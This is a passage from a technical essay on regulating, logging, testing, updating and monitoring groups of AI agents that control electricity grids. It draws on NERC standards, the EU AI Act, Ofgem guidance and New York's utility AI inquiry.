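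The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, defines a remedial action scheme in its rule on PRC-012-2 as one that detects "predetermined" conditions. Engineers write down the conditions and the response to each, so after an event they can check whether the scheme responded as designed. A neural network has no such list. Reviewers can check whether its response stayed within the limits and whether the approved version gives the same response to the same data, which is a weaker test.

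The standard's definition of a change also assumes fixed logic. Owners need a new review if they change the conditions a scheme monitors, its actions, its redundancy, its hardware (except for like-for-like replacements) or its logic (except to correct errors). Changing only the level at which the scheme acts doesn't require a review. In one of NERC's examples of this, an owner raises the trigger for disconnecting load from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes.

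Such a change can be dangerous in a group of agents. In the earlier oscillation example with three agents, raising the fraction each agent corrects from 0.5 to 0.7 increases $Nk$ from 1.5 to 2.1, past the limit of 2, so each swing is 10% larger than the one before. The exception for correcting errors is also risky, because retraining a network to remove one mistake may change its behaviour in unrelated situations. In ordinary code, a programmer can correct one line without changing the rest.

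The testing timetable is also too slow for agents that are updated often. Owners must test each scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if it has limited impact, and the first six-year round is due by 1 January 2027. An agent updated monthly would go through 72 versions between six-yearly tests. Owners must also analyse each operation of a scheme within 120 days. An agent that adjusts voltage ten times a second makes 864,000 adjustments a day, so its owner would have to analyse whole activations, from voltage dip to recovery, and only a sample of the individual commands.

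The coordinator has the final say on what counts as a component. This provision suits agents well because the coordinator could count software that several agents share as one component. The N-1 list for a multi-agent controller should include shared software in the same way.

PRC-029-1, a newer standard for inverters that took effect on 1 October 2026, may be a better model for judging learned behaviour. According to Coyne, owners must show through studies or settings that their plants can stay connected during a disturbance, and later show through recordings that they did. The requirement for recordings starts only once the recording equipment is due to be in place.

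### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This probably covers an agent that re-energizes lines but not one that forecasts demand for trading. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the Chattanooga agents may fall outside the Act, although they could oscillate or act on false data as learned agents could.

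The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of training data, document the design, make the system log events automatically, and ensure that it is accurate, robust and secure. It must also design the system so that human supervisors can understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The utility using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and keep its logs for at least six months.

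The Act requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so a person does not have to approve every command. A standing order like the one for the evening peak could therefore be acceptable if the operator can intervene in time.

The Act differs from PRC-012-2 in two ways. For electricity systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, and there is no equivalent of the reliability coordinator. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider planned and assessed them at the start. This rule suits learning agents better than a fixed list of changes, but it relies on the provider to predict how the agents will change.

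None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026, because an amending regulation had postponed them for this category from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, relies on voluntary guidance for now. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) covers governance, risk and staff competence, and Ofgem added a practice on explainability in the May 2026 version. In June, Ofgem asked companies how they check that their AI systems, including those for system balancing, work safely. SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026) reports that the answers will help Ofgem decide whether more guidance is needed.

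Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (August 2026) recommends keeping an auditable record of how an AI system produced its output and how people used it. It also advises against relying on an AI recommendation for major investments if nobody can explain or challenge it. Ofgem was writing about investment decisions, which take months. An operator has far less time to challenge a switching plan, so most of the scrutiny has to happen before the controller is approved.

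### Federal action and New York's inquiry

Much of the federal activity in 2026 concerned AI as a source of electricity demand. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). In November, NERC and PJM, which runs a large transmission grid in the eastern United States, sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules may make the grid easier to control by limiting sudden changes in demand, but they don't govern the controllers themselves.

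FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), a cybersecurity rule, is more relevant to groups of agents. It approves protections against a coordinated attack on many facilities that each have little impact alone. A fleet of small batteries controlled by similar agents poses the same kind of combined risk, even where the standard doesn't cover it.

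On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days, by mid-November. The order starts an inquiry and does not present findings, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission's concerns include hallucinations, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". Utilities will have to report twice a year and specify whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

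The uses reported so far include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images, which mostly involve analysis rather than control. A list of uses could also miss dangers that arise from how agents interact, because 40 agents might appear as one entry or as 40 unrelated ones. The commission would learn more by asking which systems can send commands to equipment and which exchange messages with one another.

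### A log for several agents

Explaining a particular decision requires records that an inventory doesn't contain. An expert told Wilden that most utilities lacked the records to reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Energy Central's *The ROI Case for an AI Flight Recorder in Utility Operations*, a practitioner's post, argues that most organizations built their logs for troubleshooting, not accountability.

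Decisions not to act are especially likely to go unrecorded. Utility Dive gives the example of a security tool that reduces 10,000 daily events to 500 alerts, leaving 9,500 dismissals that most utilities could not explain. A grid agent that wrongly does nothing during a voltage dip would leave a similar gap in the utility's records unless it logs that decision.

For the earlier example in which A and B support a low voltage and discount C, the entry from A's agent might contain:

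| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 16:58:00.120, with a clock error below 1 millisecond |
| Inputs | Own voltage of 0.93 per unit, measured at 16:57:59.900 |
| Messages | B sent 0.94 (message 4417); C sent 1.05 (message 4102), discounted |
| Software version | Agent 2.3, permission layer 1.8, grid model of 3 May |
| Command | 163 kilovars for 15 minutes; the permission layer made no change |
| Approval | 60-second veto period passed without an objection; name of the operator on duty |
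| Outcome | Inverter supplied 161 kilovars; voltage at A rose to 0.942 |

Without synchronized clocks, an investigator could get the order of events wrong. If agent A's clock is 300 milliseconds ahead of agent B's and a message from A takes 50 milliseconds to reach B, the message will appear in the logs as received 250 milliseconds before it was sent. Satellite clocks are accurate enough to prevent this, and numbering the messages preserves their order even if a clock fails.

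Each agent should record the messages it receives as well as those it sends. If C sends 0.80 to A and 0.97 to B, only comparing A's and B's records will reveal the discrepancy. The agents should also send their records to storage they can't edit.

With a complete log, an investigator can run the same software on the same inputs and check that it produces the same command. If a neural network makes random choices, the log must also include the random seed. Repeating the run may be impossible with a language model on a vendor's server, because the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model. For such a model, the log must contain the full instructions, tool calls, results and replies. These records show what the model read and did, but its explanations for its actions may be unreliable.

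If 40 agents each write ten 500-byte log entries a second, they produce about 17 gigabytes a day, which is little enough for a utility to keep everything for months.

### Which changes require new tests

| Change | Main risk | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Different behaviour in any situation | All simulation and fault tests for the whole group, then shadow mode |
| Additional agent | Oscillation; a total above the circuit's limit | Group tests at the new size, hardware test of the new device, then closed loop with lower caps |
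| New gain or limit | Oscillation or excessive response | Stability, delay and limit tests |
| Altered grid | Wrong predictions; unsuitable protection settings | Simulation with the new grid model, N-1 tests, a manual test of the voltage response |
| Changed data source | Late or wrong inputs | Tests with old and false data, then shadow mode |
| Vendor update | Unknown until the vendor explains it | The same as for a new model, unless the vendor can show that the change is narrower |

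An agent that keeps learning in service becomes a new model each time it learns. The practical solution is to freeze the approved version, train a copy elsewhere and submit that copy as an update. The effects of small updates can accumulate, so testers should compare each update with the last version that passed every test as well as with its immediate predecessor.

Vendor updates are the easiest changes to miss. NERC's CIP-010 standard requires utilities to keep a baseline of the software and settings on important computers and to control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and change an AI tool's behaviour without altering that baseline. Vendor contracts should therefore fix the model version and require notice of any change.

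The utility can also run a stored set of cases every night and compare the decisions with those of the approved version. If an update changes 2% of decisions, 200 independent cases have a 98% chance of revealing at least one difference. This comparison works for agents that always give the same answer to the same input. Language-model agents may give different answers from run to run, so testers would have to compare how often each version breaks a limit or chooses the wrong tool.

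### One update, two versions

An update can pass all its tests and still cause trouble while only some agents have it. Suppose microgrids A and B share a circuit, and their agents follow a rule that only one of them responds to a voltage dip, by supplying 300 kilovars. The old version picks the microgrid with the lower voltage, and the new version picks the one with more spare capacity. During a dip, A measures 0.945 per unit and has 500 kilovars to spare, while B measures 0.940 and has 300. If only A has been updated, both respond and supply 600 kilovars in total, and if only B has been updated, neither responds.

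| A's version | B's version | Who responds | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | B | 300 kilovars |
| New | Old | A and B | 600 kilovars |
| Old | New | Nobody | 0 |
| New | New | A | 300 kilovars |

If A gets the update first, both agents respond and together exceed the circuit's 400-kilovar limit, which the permission layer can prevent. If B gets the update first, neither agent responds because each predicts that the other will, and the voltage stays low. The permission layer can't correct this because there is no command to block.

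Testing a group of agents entirely on the old version and then entirely on the new one can miss faults that occur only when the versions are mixed. Testing every mixture is feasible for three agents, which have eight combinations of two versions, but 40 agents have about a trillion. Forbidding mixtures is simpler. Every message can carry a version number, and an agent that receives a number different from its own can stop coordinating, return gradually to fixed local settings and alert the operator.

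### Staged updates and going back

Software companies often limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first. For grid agents, the update should go first to a whole group that coordinates only with one another, such as all the agents on one circuit. The new version can run there in shadow mode beside the old one for a few weeks. The utility then pauses coordination, leaves the inverters on local settings, switches every agent to the new version and resumes coordination only after each agent has confirmed the change. If one agent doesn't confirm, the whole group stays on the old version.

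The trial on the first circuit should last long enough to include difficult conditions, such as an evening peak in a heatwave. If none occur, the utility can postpone the wider update or keep the caps low until they do.

Rolling back an update also has to involve the whole group of agents. Each agent needs a saved copy of its old settings as well as its old software, because gains or trust scores from the new version may mean something different in the old one. If the old version is no longer safe, for instance because the update closed a security hole or the utility has since rebuilt the circuit, fixed local settings are a better fallback.

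### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the grid, the data or the agents' performance that makes earlier tests less relevant. One measure of drift is how often inputs fall outside the tested range. If testers covered loads up to 480 amperes on a circuit and newly installed car chargers regularly push it to 495, the circuit is still below its 500-ampere limit, but the agents are working in untested conditions. Another warning sign is a rise in the share of commands that the permission layer blocks or changes.

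The most useful check may be to compare predictions with results. Suppose the agents' errors in predicting a voltage rise normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.003 per unit. After a change on the circuit, the real rise starts to exceed the prediction by 0.002 on average. An alarm that needs a single error above 0.009 would take about 100 activations to notice. A cumulative sum is faster:

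$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 0.001)$$

Here $e_t$ is the measured rise minus the predicted rise in activation $t$, and $S$ starts at zero. Random errors mostly cancel out, while a persistent error accumulates. With the alarm set at 0.015, this method detects the change after about 14 activations, or a week at two activations a day. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it gives a false alarm about once every four months, compared with once a year for the slower rule. A second sum with the sign reversed would catch rises smaller than predicted.

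An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. The operator can reduce the agents' authority while engineers check the sensors, the grid layout and the software versions. Retraining immediately would be a mistake if the cause is a broken sensor, because the agents would learn to rely on its readings.

### Incident review

Under PRC-012-2, incident reviewers check whether the conditions should have triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had unintended effects. The owner must also investigate cases where the scheme was expected to act but did not. That rule would cover the dip that neither A nor B responded to.

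When two agents running different versions both fail to respond to an event, each may have behaved exactly as designed, so reviewing them separately would find no fault. Reviewers also have to check whether the agents' decisions made sense together. They can replay the event with both agents on the same version. If one of them now responds, the mix of versions caused the failure.

Owners have 120 days for this analysis. That may be reasonable for a full report, but other circuits may be running the same software, so the utility should save the logs and decide on the first day whether the agents on those circuits can keep their authority. Under PRC-012-2, an owner that finds a deficiency then has six months to submit a plan for correcting it. The AI Act's 2024 text is stricter about notification and gives a provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical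 infrastructure.

The review should also cover dangerous commands that the permission layer blocked, since they reveal faults before anyone is hurt. Testers can then add each event to the permanent test set, along with variations in voltage, timing and update order, so that the next version is tested on more than an exact repeat.
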